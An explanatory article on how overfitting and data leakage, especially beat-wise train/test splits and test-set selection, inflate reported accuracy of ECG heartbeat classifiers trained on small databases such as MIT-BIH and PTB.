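# Overfitting and data leakage in ECG classifiers trained on small datasets

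## Electrocardiograms, heartbeat databases and how a classifier is scored

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. Doctors read it to find abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and other heart disease, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do the same. Papers often report that such a network is 95 to 100% accurate on a small public database, but many of these networks do much worse on new patients.

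Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network*, rebuilt a heartbeat classifier from *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018) and scored it twice on the same database. It classified 93.1% of the test beats correctly when they randomly split individual heartbeats between training and test data. The same design scored 81.2% when no patient appeared in both sets.

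Overfitting and leakage can both make a reported score too high. A model overfits when it learns features peculiar to its training data and therefore performs worse on new data. Leakage is any route by which information about the test data reaches the model or its tuning before the test. Leakage hides overfitting because a model that has learned peculiarities of the training data still scores well if the test data share them.

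### Beats, recordings and patients

Each heartbeat produces a short series of waves in the trace. The small P wave appears when the heart's upper chambers activate, the tall, narrow QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave when the ventricles recover. The highest point of the QRS complex, the R peak, is the easiest to find, so software uses it to locate beats and measure the time between them.

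A lead measures the voltage between particular points on the body, giving one electrical view of the heart, so the same beat looks different in each lead. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads: three limb leads (I, II, III), three augmented limb leads (aVR, aVL, aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6). Doctors use the differences between leads in diagnosis. A heart attack can show as abnormal Q waves, a raised segment between the QRS complex and the T wave, or an inverted T wave, and *EvoMBN* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) identifies leads II, III and aVF as the most informative for an attack in the lower wall of the heart.

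A heartbeat is one cycle of P wave, QRS complex and T wave. A recording is a continuous trace that may hold thousands of beats, and a patient may have several recordings. Researchers can therefore split the data into training and test sets by beat, by recording or by patient. A beat-wise split assigns individual beats at random, so one patient's beats can be in both sets. A recording-wise split keeps each recording whole, and a patient-wise split keeps all of a patient's data in one set.

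A diagnosis can also apply to a single beat, a stretch of rhythm or a patient. A premature ventricular contraction, in which the ventricles fire early, is a single beat, and the beats on either side may be ordinary. Atrial fibrillation applies to a stretch of rhythm, and a heart attack applies to the patient. When researchers cut a heart attack patient's recording into beats, every beat is labeled "heart attack", including any that look healthy.

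### Three small public datasets

Heartbeat classifiers are usually tested on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification* (Prakash, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025), a review of 106 studies, found it the most used database. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital built it from recordings that patients made with portable recorders between 1975 and 1979. It holds 48 two-lead recordings of about half an hour each, from 47 people, because records 201 and 202 come from the same man.

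The *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* contains 23 recordings drawn at random from a pool of about 4,000 and 25 chosen because they contained rare but clinically important arrhythmias. Moody and Mark (2005) therefore warn against using its pooled results to estimate how common arrhythmias are in general.

The database's labels are good. A simple detector first marked every beat it found as normal. Two cardiologists then each corrected a separate paper printout of every recording, and the team settled all disagreements by consensus. PhysioNet, the online archive that hosts the database, lists only 23 single-beat corrections up to June 2010 among about 109,000 beat labels. It also notes one recording in which all the beats with a conduction block were first labelled "normal". Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to explain inflated scores on this database.

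The PTB Diagnostic ECG Database, from Germany's national metrology institute, holds 549 recordings of 290 people, one to five per person. Every recording has the twelve standard leads and three more from a different electrode arrangement. *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database* (Bousseljot, 2004) counts diagnoses by person: 148 people had had a heart attack, 52 were healthy controls, and most of the others had another heart disease. Studies of heart attack detection commonly use only the 148 patients and 52 controls. Liu and colleagues count 368 recordings from these patients and 80 from the controls.

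Khan and Hussain (2021) posted a more recent collection, *ECG Images dataset of Cardiac Patients*, on the data-sharing site Mendeley. It consists of pictures of twelve-lead ECGs from a cardiology hospital in Multan, Pakistan. *Characterization of Heart Diseases per Single Lead Using ECG Images and CNN-2D* lists 928 images: 284 from healthy people, 239 from heart attack patients, 233 from patients with an abnormal heartbeat and 172 from people with a past heart attack. It also reports 928 participants, one for each image, but the true number must be lower if the heart attack class contains many duplicates, as *Enhancing Heart Disease Diagnosis Using ECG Signal Reconstruction and Deep Transfer Learning* reports.

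### The five heartbeat classes

The cardiologists who labelled the MIT-BIH recordings used about fifteen types of beat. A standard from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation groups these into five classes. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes the grouping, and the counts below come from Cao and colleagues.

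| Class | Beats it includes | Whole database | DS1 | DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, normal-type | Normal beats, bundle branch block beats, atrial and nodal escape beats | 90,631 | 45,866 | 44,259 |
| S, supraventricular ectopic | Premature beats that start above the ventricles | 2,781 | 944 | 1,837 |
| V, ventricular ectopic | Premature ventricular contractions, ventricular escape beats | 7,236 | 3,788 | 3,221 |
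| F, fusion | Blends of a ventricular and a normal beat | 803 | 415 | 388 |
| Q, unclassifiable or paced | Pacemaker beats, blends of a paced and a normal beat, unclassifiable beats | 8,043 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 109,494 | 51,021 | 49,712 |

Class N, the "normal-type" class, includes beats that are not healthy. For example, it includes beats with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that changes the shape of every beat it affects.

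DS1 and DS2 are the standard training and test halves of the database. Silva and colleagues point out that the American standard specifies databases, classes and measures but leaves the split to the researcher. Philip de Chazal and colleagues therefore divided the recordings patient-wise into two sets of 22. They started with odd and even record numbers, then exchanged some recordings to balance the classes. They also left out the four recordings that contain paced beats, which reduces class Q from 8,043 beats to 15. Only seven of those are in DS2, so a single beat changes the recall for class Q by 14 percentage points, and a score for Q on DS2 is almost meaningless.

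The split has a small flaw, because record 201 is in DS1 and record 202 is in DS2, but both come from the same man. Moody and Mark advise keeping his two recordings together.

### What a convolutional network does with a beat

Most of these networks are convolutional, and Kachuee and colleagues built a typical small one that works on one lead. Their program takes a ten-second window, rescales it to run from zero to one, and finds the R peaks as local maxima above 0.9. It takes the median time between R peaks as the length of a heartbeat in that window. Starting at each R peak, it cuts out a piece 1.2 times that long and pads the end with zeros so that all pieces have the same length. The network receives each piece as a list of voltages at successive moments.

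A convolutional layer slides a short row of weights, called a kernel, along this list. At each position it multiplies the five numbers under the kernel by the kernel's five weights and adds the results. The sum is large wherever the trace has the shape that the weights describe, such as a steep rise. Kachuee and colleagues used 32 kernels in each layer, so each layer produces 32 new traces, each marking where one kind of shape occurs. The next layer applies its kernels to those traces and can detect combinations of shapes.

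Pooling layers between the convolutional layers slide a window of five values along their input, two places at a time, and keep only the largest value in each window, which roughly halves the length. After eleven convolutional layers and five pooling layers, the final layers turn the result into five probabilities, one per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability.

The network's weights start at arbitrary values. The training program runs labelled beats through the network, measures how far its probabilities are from the correct labels, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The eleven convolutional layers of this small network hold about 52,000 weights. Training adjusts them only to lower the error on the training beats, so it doesn't favour shapes that mark a disease over shapes that mark a particular person or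 recorder.

### Training, validation and test data

For this reason, researchers divide their data into parts. The model learns its weights from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as the number of layers or when to stop. Guo, Sim and Matuszewski (2018), in *Inter-Patient ECG Classification with Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, stopped training once the validation error had gone 50 passes without improving. Researchers should not use the test set until all those choices are final. A researcher who tries twenty designs and reports the one with the best test score has in effect used the test set for tuning, which is also leakage.

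With few patients, a single test set is small and its score depends heavily on who happens to be in it. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts (folds), trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats until each fold has been the test set once, and averages the five scores. Liu and colleagues did this with the PTB database and kept each patient inside a single fold. Cross-validation does not by itself prevent leakage. If one patient's beats are in several folds, all five scores are inflated, and their close agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

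A test score estimates how a model will perform on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the test cases are as independent of the training cases as future patients will be. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) illustrates this with twins. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the data in effect contain a noisy duplicate, and the model can learn about the test case from its sibling. Two heartbeats recorded from the same person, minutes apart and through the same electrodes, are usually more alike than data from twins.

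Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the example of normalising training and test data together, which lets information about the test data into the training data. For clinical datasets with many samples per patient, it advises putting all of a patient's samples in the same split or fold. Regulators take the same position in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. Its fourth principle, in the UK government's text, is that training data must be independent of the test set.

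### Measures, and a program that always answers "normal"

In DS2, 44,259 of the 49,712 beats are normal-type, so a program that ignores the ECG and always answers "normal" is right 89.0% of the time. It never detects an arrhythmia, and this failure is obvious from other measures.

| Measure | Definition | Always "normal", on DS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all beats classified correctly | 89.0% |
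| Recall (also sensitivity) | Share of the true cases of a class that the program finds | 100% for N, 0% for every other class |
| Precision | Share of the program's alarms for a class that are true | 89.0% for N, no alarms for the others |
| Macro-F1 | F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), worked out for each class and then averaged with equal weight | 0.19 |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5, the same as guessing |

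The macro-F1 of 0.19 is the mean of an F1 of 0.94 for class N and zero for each of the other four classes. AUC is calculated from a graded score for each beat, such as a probability, and does not depend on the alarm threshold. It also hardly changes with how rare the disease is, so a classifier can have a high AUC but poor precision for a rare disease.

Accuracy can also mislead when it is calculated for a single class. Guo and colleagues report that de Chazal's classifier had an accuracy of 94.6%, a recall of 75.9% and a precision of 38.5% for S beats. At those rates, it found about 1,390 of the 1,837 S beats in DS2, missed about 440 and wrongly labelled about 2,230 other beats as S. A program that never reports an S beat would make only 1,837 errors and have a higher accuracy, 96.3%, but its F1 score would be 0%, compared with 51% for de Chazal's classifier.

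An accuracy figure therefore needs to be compared with its baseline, the score from always answering "normal", which varies between test sets. Kachuee and colleagues reported 93.4% for their network, and Cao and colleagues reported 93.1% with a beat-wise split. But Kachuee's test set had about equal numbers of all five classes after augmentation (making extra examples by altering real ones), so its baseline is about 20%, while the baseline for Cao's beat-wise test set is 82.8%. When no patient was in both the training and test sets, Cao's network reached 81.2%, below the 89.0% baseline on DS2, though it found most of the V beats, which the baseline misses entirely.

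Baseline accuracy also depends on whether people or recordings are counted. Among the 200 people in the PTB database who are either heart attack patients or controls, always answering "heart attack" is right for 74% of people but 82% of recordings, because the patients have more recordings each. Precision falls as a condition gets rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. The builders of the MIT-BIH database deliberately added rare arrhythmias, so precision measured on it is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

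### Three claims that one figure may have to support

How the data are split into training and test sets determines whether "93% accurate" applies to patients in general, as readers tend to assume, or only to a much narrower set of cases.

The narrowest claim is that the classifier works on new beats from patients it has already trained on. Sometimes that is all a user needs. Guo and colleagues describe earlier studies that trained on two and a half to five minutes of each test patient's own ECG and tested on the rest. They accept that this can work where an expert labels part of a 24-hour recording, but doubt that it can for people who record themselves at home for a few minutes. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. Even when the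 claim is this narrow, a random beat-wise split is an easier test than real use, because it puts training beats both before and after the test beats, while a real monitor can learn only from past beats.

A claim about how a classifier performs on new patients at the same hospital requires a patient-wise split. This is internal validation, which means testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data. DS1 and DS2 are designed for this kind of test.

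A claim that a classifier will work in new hospitals needs external validation, which means testing on data from a source that played no part in building the model. A patient-wise split is not a substitute. All the recordings in DS1 and DS2 come from one laboratory, and PhysioNet's list of equipment shows that six of the laboratory's nine portable recorders supplied recordings to both halves. If a network adapted to the quirks of those six recorders, its score on DS2 would not drop as a result.

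## Why a hundred thousand heartbeats from 47 people is a small dataset

Record 115 of the MIT-BIH database holds 1,953 beats from a 39-year-old woman, all of them normal. Record 111, from a 47-year-old woman, holds 2,123 beats with left bundle branch block and one premature ventricular contraction. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* gives the counts for every recording, and in many of them nearly all the beats are of one type. A person's beats change so little in half an hour that those after the first few dozen add little information about other people's heartbeats.

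In DS1, for example, all 3,940 beats with left bundle branch block come from two patients, and the 4,109 in DS2 come from two others. In *Interpatient ECG Heartbeat Classification with an Adversarial Convolutional Neural Network*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on DS1 and tested it on DS2. Beats with this block count as normal-type, and the network correctly classified 100% of the normal-type beats from one of the two DS2 patients but only 61% from the other.

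### Counting independent beats

Survey statisticians have a correction for this problem, because people from one village or school also resemble each other. It converts a number of related observations into the number of independent ones that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of beats, m is the number of beats per patient, and ρ is the correlation between two beats of the same patient in whatever the researcher is averaging, such as whether the classifier got each beat right. The effective sample size is n when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of patients when ρ is 1, because a patient's beats then all have the same value.

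The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If each beat's value has variance σ², the sum of m independent beats has variance mσ². If the beats are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different beats adds ρσ², so the total is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing n by that factor gives the effective sample size.

With 100,000 beats from 44 patients, each patient supplies about 2,273 beats. A within-patient correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 228, to about 440 independent beats. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is about 1,137, which leaves about 88. These values of ρ are illustrative, and the real one depends on the classifier and the type of beat, but even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 100,000 beats to about 4,200.

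When m is this large, the result is very close to the number of patients divided by ρ, and the number of beats hardly matters. At ρ = 0.1, recording the same 44 people for twice as long would raise the effective sample size from 438 to 439, while recording 44 more people would double it. (The 44 recordings without paced beats actually come from 43 people, which lowers the two results to about 428 and 86.)

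The formula assumes that every patient supplies the same number of beats and that all pairs of beats within a patient are equally correlated. Neither is true of this database. The formula also strictly applies only to averages, such as accuracy, so it is only a rough guide to how much a network can learn from the data.

### What a network learns from 22 patients

Kachuee and colleagues' small network has roughly one convolutional weight for every beat in DS1. But those beats come from only 22 recordings, so at ρ = 0.1 there are more than 200 weights per independent beat. With that many weights, very many settings fit the training beats about equally well, and some of them rely on features that only a few of the training patients have. The ratio alone does not prove overfitting, because large networks can still work well on new data.

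The rarer classes come from the fewest patients. The table, calculated from PhysioNet's counts, shows which recording supplies the most beats of each class in each half of the database.

| Class | Largest source in DS1 | Share of the class in DS1 | Largest source in DS2 | Share of the class in DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Record 215 | 7% | Record 212 | 6% |
| S | Record 209 | 41% | Record 232 | 75% |
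| V | Record 208 | 26% | Record 233 | 26% |
| F | Record 208 | 90% | Record 213 | 93% |

Almost all the fusion beats in DS1, the training set, come from a 23-year-old woman, and almost all those in DS2, the test set, come from a 61-year-old man. Zhang and colleagues call their results for this class unsatisfactory and blame the small number of training beats. But DS1 has over 400 fusion beats, so the small number of people is probably at least as much to blame.

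Researchers usually look for overfitting by plotting the training error and the validation error after each pass through the training set. Early in training both errors fall, because the network is learning shapes that many patients share, such as the wide QRS complex of a ventricular beat. Later it starts to fit details of individual training patients, so the training error keeps falling while the validation error levels off and then rises. Researchers then stop the training, or go back to the weights that gave the lowest validation error. In *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiograms*, for example, Raghu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) cut training from 100 passes to 50 on their smallest dataset because they saw significant overfitting after that point.

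This check works only if the validation patients are new to the network. If a researcher picks the validation beats at random from the same recordings as the training beats, details peculiar to each patient help the network on both sets, so both curves fall together and stay close. The result looks healthy, so training continues well past the point where it has begun to make the network worse for new patients.

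Zhang and colleagues chose 20% of their training data at random for validation and do not mention keeping patients separate. This did not inflate their DS2 score, because the validation data contained no DS2 recordings. But if the same patients were in both the training and validation data, the stopping rule could not detect overfitting to those patients, so the network they tested may have been worse than it needed to be.

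### Overfitting by selection

Choosing a model by its test score is leakage, and when the test set is small, much of the winner's lead may be luck.

Suppose ten models each have an 80% chance of diagnosing any new patient correctly, and a researcher tests all ten on the same 20 patients. Each model has a 21% chance of getting 18 or more patients right, a score of at least 90%. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the ten does so, and a 51% chance that at least one scores 95% or more. The researcher could easily report 95% accuracy for a model that will be right for 80% of future patients. These figures assume that the models make mistakes independently. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

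Few researchers would say they tested ten models, but each choice made using test scores adds to the number they compared. Training for 100 passes and reporting the pass with the best test score means choosing among 100 versions of the network. Trying different numbers of layers on the test set adds more versions, as does moving the alarm threshold until the F1 score on the test patients peaks. If researchers make these choices on validation data instead, the chosen model's validation score will be too high, but its score on an untouched test set will be fair.

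The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a gain from luck. They added a second, small network that was meant to stop the main network from overfitting to patients. It tries to identify the patient from the main network's features, and training pushes the main network towards features that make this identification fail. They compared five strengths of this pressure on DS2. From weakest to strongest, the recall for S beats was 69.1%, 78.8%, 60.3%, 60.7% and 67.7%, compared with 69.1% without the second network. The setting that gave the headline result of 78.8% was the only one that beat the plain network, while one equalled it and three were worse.

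The component may well help at the right setting, but the published comparison can't show that, because it used the same patients to find the best setting and to measure its benefit. The gain over the plain network is about 178 beats, and a single patient could account for all of them. Philip de Chazal's team had avoided this problem by comparing twelve versions of their classifier on DS1 and using DS2 only to assess the version they chose.

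### One woman's 1,382 beats

Test results are unstable when there are few patients, even without leakage or selection. Record 232, from a 76-year-old woman, contains 1,382 of the 1,837 S beats in DS2, or 75%. A classifier that found all of her S beats and no others would have a recall of 75%, while one that missed all of hers and found the rest would have a recall of 25%.

She is also an unusual patient. S beats are normally occasional, but they make up 78% of her recording. PhysioNet's notes describe a very slow underlying heart rhythm, frequent runs of atrial beats at 80 to 90 per minute, and pauses of up to six seconds.

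Zhang and colleagues report that their network found 78.8% of S beats overall. Unusually, they also publish results for each recording. The network found 95.6% of the S beats in record 232 but, based on their table, only 126 of the 454 (28%) in the other recordings. It found none in nine of the sixteen DS2 recordings that contain S beats. Averaging the recall over those sixteen recordings, so that every patient counts equally, gives about 23%, although some of them have only one or two S beats.

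The same patient dominates comparisons between designs. Zhang and colleagues also tested their network without two timing features, which compare the gap before a beat with the patient's average gap and with the average of the previous ten gaps. Without these features, recall for S beats was only 6.3%, so adding them gained about 1,330 beats. The full network found only 126 S beats outside record 232, so at least 1,200 of the gained beats must have come from this one woman. The timing features may be just as useful for other patients, but DS2 contains little evidence of it. Published rankings of classifiers by their S scores on DS2 probably depend largely on how well each one classifies her beats.

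The problem is less extreme when every patient counts once, but 22 patients are still few. If a classifier labels 18 of 22 patients correctly, its score is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 93%. If it labels 180 of 220 correctly, the score is the same, but the interval is about 76% to 86%. Calculating the interval from 49,712 beats as if they were independent makes it much too narrow.

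### How much augmentation helps

Augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data, is the most common remedy for a small training set. It can teach the network that a little noise or a small shift in time does not change the diagnosis. The copies add no patients, though, and they are legitimate only if the researcher makes them from training data after the split.

Raghu and colleagues tested how much data augmentation helps on eight tasks with twelve-lead ECGs, keeping the test patients separate from those used for training and validation. For most tasks, they used 1,000 ECGs for training and validation. They compared their own method, TaskAug, with four older ones: blanking out part of the trace, blanking out stretches of time and bands of frequency, warping a trace towards a reference trace, and SMOTE, which creates a new example on the line between two similar examples of the rare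 class. TaskAug learns from validation data which distortions to apply and how strongly, with separate strengths for ECGs with and without the condition. The table gives the AUC for each task, multiplied by 100.

| Condition to detect | Share of ECGs with it | No augmentation | TaskAug | Range of the four older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 1% | 72.6 | 78.4 | 72.8–77.9 |
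| Atrial fibrillation | 5% | 79.8 | 82.8 | 77.2–79.0 |
| Heart attack | 25% | 80.0 | 82.3 | 81.1–81.2 |
| Hypertrophy (any kind) | 12% | 84.3 | 83.7 | 80.4–83.9 |
| ST or T wave changes | 22% | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.0–87.7 |
| Conduction disturbance | 24% | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.8–83.8 |
| Low cardiac output (all available ECGs) | 4% | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.0–68.3 |
| High pressure in the lung capillaries | 26% | 66.7 | 67.9 | 66.4–67.3 |

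TaskAug gained 1.9 points on average. Its results ranged from a gain of 5.8 points for right ventricular hypertrophy to a loss of 0.6 for hypertrophy in general, where no method helped. Only the gain for heart attacks was statistically significant. Picking the best method for each row and quoting its gain would again be selection on the test set.

Augmentation helped most with the rarest condition. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 ECGs contain only about ten cases, and Raghu and colleagues suspect that augmentation helps there mainly because it works as oversampling. The gains shrank as the training set grew to 2,500 and 5,000 ECGs.

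A distortion can also destroy the difference between a diseased trace and a healthy one. Atrial fibrillation appears as irregular gaps between beats, so stretching parts of a healthy trace can make it look like fibrillation while its label still reads "healthy". All four older methods lowered the AUC for fibrillation. TaskAug raised it, and had learned to warp healthy traces less than diseased ones. Nemati (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR*, addressed the same danger with a method that stretches and rescales the trace only between one R peak and the next, so that the waves keep their order.

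Gains from data augmentation on one dataset may not carry over to another. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Generalization of 12-Lead ECG Classification Using Advanced Augmentations*, trained a network on 6,877 Chinese ECGs with four augmentation methods. In cross-validation on the Chinese data, all four raised the F1 score significantly. The best, labeled "Random", improved it by 2.8%, to 0.757. On 4,175 ECGs from the United States, only two of the four helped significantly, and "Random" was not one of them. The best score there was 0.588, a gain of 2.3%. Even the best augmentation therefore recovered only a small part of the performance the network lost when tested on the American data.

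Some researchers train a second network to generate artificial ECGs. Núñez, Arjona and Béjar (2024), in *Synthetic ECG Generation for Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning in Arrhythmia Classification*, used three such generators to help a classifier recognise seven heart rhythms, and averaged each result over 25 runs. On PTB-XL, a German collection of ECGs from 18,885 patients, the F1 score was 0.619 with real data alone and between 0.567 and 0.598 with artificial ECGs added. On a Chinese collection, the scores with and without artificial data were very close, but they reported gains on every measure when they merged the two collections. The result on PTB-XL is not surprising, since the collection has only 20 examples of one of the seven rhythms and 34 of another, which gives a generator little to learn from.

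### Regularisation and pretraining

Regularisation covers changes to training, such as early stopping, that make it harder for a network to fit small details. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Núñez and colleagues used a search program to set the dropout rate, which came out at 47% for PTB-XL and 38% for the Chinese collection, a dataset with more than twice as many patients. This fits the expectation that smaller datasets need more dropout, although two datasets are not much evidence. A search like this needs validation patients who are absent from the training data. Otherwise it will tend to choose too little regularisation, because memorising patients will improve the validation score.

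Transfer learning adds information from patients in another dataset. The researcher trains a network on a large collection, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains only the last layer or two on the small dataset, which leaves far fewer weights to fit. Zhang and colleagues' network condenses each beat into 64 numbers, and a final layer that turns them into scores for five classes has only 325 weights.

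How much this helps depends on the data used to train the borrowed layers. Núñez and colleagues pretrained classifiers on artificial ECGs alone, then retrained the final layers on real ones. With all the real PTB-XL training data, the best of these classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.426, against 0.619 for a network trained only on real data. With a fifth of the real data, where pretraining should help most, the scores fell to 0.379 and 0.575. The only advantage was faster training. The convolutional layers stayed frozen, so they kept any flaws they had learned from the artificial ECGs.

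Real recordings from many people are a better starting point. By 2026 several research groups had released ECG models pretrained on millions of hospital recordings. A common method is to hide parts of each trace and train the network to fill them in, which requires no diagnoses. This exposes the model to variation between a very large number of people, which augmentation cannot extract from 22 recordings. The advantage may be smaller for the MIT-BIH database than for others, because its recordings are long and have two leads, while most hospital ECGs last ten seconds and have twelve. A pretrained model can also overfit if researchers adjust all its weights on a few dozen patients.

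Pretraining avoids leakage only if the pretraining data also exclude the test patients, which is easy to get wrong with public ECGs. For example, the large collection that Nemati used draws on PhysioNet's 2021 challenge data, which include the small PTB database.

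## Heartbeats of one patient on both sides of the split

The simplest way to test a heartbeat classifier is to cut the 48 MIT-BIH recordings into about 109,000 beats, shuffle them, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. Common machine-learning software can shuffle and split the beats in one line of code. This puts beats from every patient in both sets, a problem that a collection of unrelated photographs would not have. The average recording has about 2,280 beats, so roughly 1,825 go into training and 455 into the test set.

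About 96% of test beats also sit next to a training beat. Each neighbouring beat has an 80% chance of being in training, so the chance that both neighbours are test beats is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The chance that none of the five beats on either side is in training is about one in ten million. In effect, the network has already trained on labelled beats from the same heart, recorded within seconds of the test beat.

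In some datasets, neighbouring pieces of a recording share data. Kachuee and colleagues cut pieces 1.2 typical beats long, so the last sixth of each piece is also the first sixth of the next. Counting the overlap at both ends, about a third of the voltages in a typical piece also appear in an adjacent one. A random split puts most of those adjacent pieces in training.

Neighbouring beats in a recording come from the same heart, and they also share electrode positions and recording noise. *Examining cross-database global training to evaluate five different methods* (2020) points out that the shapes of normal and ventricular beats differ between patients and also with the position of the electrodes on one patient. According to PhysioNet, the laboratory digitised some of the tapes at twice normal speed, which moved the 60 Hz mains hum to 30 Hz. Some recorders put the two leads up to 40 milliseconds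 out of step with each other. None of this relates to arrhythmia, but it is the same in a recording's training and test beats.

Jimenez-Perez, Alcaine and Camara (2021), in *Delineation of the electrocardiogram with a mixed-quality-annotations dataset using convolutional neural networks*, warn that the similarity between one patient's heartbeats lets a network memorise the data instead of learning general patterns. They add that leads also resemble each other. If a researcher treats the two leads of a recording as separate examples, the same heartbeat can appear in the training set through one lead and in the test set through the other.

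### Recognising the patient

An ECG is distinctive enough to identify people. Lena Biel and colleagues showed in 2001 that a single lead was enough to recognise a person within a group of 20. Some diseases make the ECG even more distinctive. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which gives the QRS complex a slurred start called a delta wave. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) treats the delta wave as a stable signature of the patient, which would make it nearly identical in two recordings of the same person, though it may differ between recordings made years apart.

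However, recognising the patient is not enough to classify a heartbeat, because most patients in the MIT-BIH database have beats of several classes. A program that identified the patient and gave every beat that patient's most common label would be right about 90.5% of the time on the 44 recordings without paced beats, only one percentage point better than always answering "normal". Recognition alone is enough for heart attacks, where all of a patient's beats have the same label. A beat-wise split mainly gives a network labelled examples of each test patient's own abnormal and normal beats. These help a lot, but the network would not have them for a new patient.

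### The standard split, and the man in both halves

The usual remedy is the DS1/DS2 split from de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly's *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features* (2004). They used a conventional statistical classifier, with measurements of each beat's shape and the time intervals around it as inputs. On DS2 it found 77.7% of V beats with a precision of 81.9%, more than twice its precision for S beats. They described these modest figures as an improvement on earlier automatic systems.

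The American testing standard, EC57, leaves the split to the researcher, as Silva and colleagues note, although Cao and colleagues write as if it required a split by patient. A study can therefore follow EC57 fully and still split the data by beat, so a statement that a classifier was "evaluated according to AAMI" (the association behind the standard) doesn't rule out leakage.

DS1 and DS2 don't fully separate patients either, because records 201 and 202 come from the same man and are on opposite sides of the split. According to PhysioNet's equipment list, both were made with the same portable recorder, labelled H. Zhang and colleagues mention that the two recordings come from one person, but a few sentences later they write that the division guarantees different patients in training and test.

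*Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), a study of very small classifiers for cheap chips, still uses exactly the same flawed division. It also counts escape beats as class S, although the standard puts them in class N, so its S scores are not strictly comparable with those of other studies on DS2.

The effect on overall accuracy must be small, because record 202 is one of 22 test recordings and contains about a twentieth of the beats. Even if training on record 201 raised the accuracy on record 202 from 80% to 100%, accuracy on DS2 would rise by only about one point. That can matter when two classifiers are half a point apart, but it can't explain a gap of ten or twenty points.

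Sraitih, Jabrane and Hajjam El Hassani (2021), in *An Automated System for ECG Arrhythmia Detection Using Machine Learning Techniques*, proposed a different split that keeps the man's recordings together. They moved records 201 and 209 to the test side and records 100 and 212 to the training side. Their best classifier was 83% accurate on five types of beat.

They designed their division to improve the results, particularly for the rarer beat types, so it is not a neutral replacement for DS1 and DS2. It also removes from training the S beats of record 209, which were 41% of the S beats in DS1. They set aside 20% of the test side as validation data and do not say whether they separated patients. If they drew that 20% beat by beat, any choice they made with the validation data used information about the test patients. A simpler fix is to keep DS1 and DS2 and drop one recording, record 202,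 from the test, which leaves the comparison with older results nearly intact.

### The same classifiers scored both ways

The most direct way to measure the effect of the split is to score the same classifier design under both kinds of split. Luz and Menotti (2011) did this in *How the choice of samples for building arrhythmia classifiers impact their performances* for the classifiers of the time, support vector machines and shallow neural networks. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two deep networks because the earlier study had none.

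The table collects several such comparisons. *Inter- and Intra-Patient ECG Heartbeat Classification For Arrhythmia Detection* (Mousavi, Afghah and Acharya, 2018) lists results under both splits for three older classifiers, by Song's group (2005), Yu and Chou (2008) and Ye's group (2010). Cao and colleagues rebuilt two networks, one by Kachuee and colleagues and one by Romdhane and Atri. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a network that takes heartbeats as two-dimensional images. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a figure the study does not report.

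| Classifier | Accuracy, beat-wise | Accuracy, DS1/DS2 | S recall, beat-wise | S recall, DS1/DS2 | F recall, beat-wise | F recall, DS1/DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song's group | 98.7 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 27.0 | 73.6 | – |
| Yu and Chou | 95.4 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 1.8 | 51.0 | 0.3 |
| Ye's group | 96.5 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 3.2 | 65.6 | – |
| Kachuee's network, rebuilt by Cao | 93.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 1.3 |
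| Romdhane and Atri's network, rebuilt by Cao | 82.7 | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D network tested by Li | – | 83.9 | 90.0 | 9.7 | 87.5 | 0.5 |

All six patient-wise accuracies are below the 89.0% baseline on DS2. The three older classifiers lost about 20 percentage points each. They scored higher than Kachuee's network under the beat-wise split and lower under the patient-wise one, so the choice of split can reverse a ranking.

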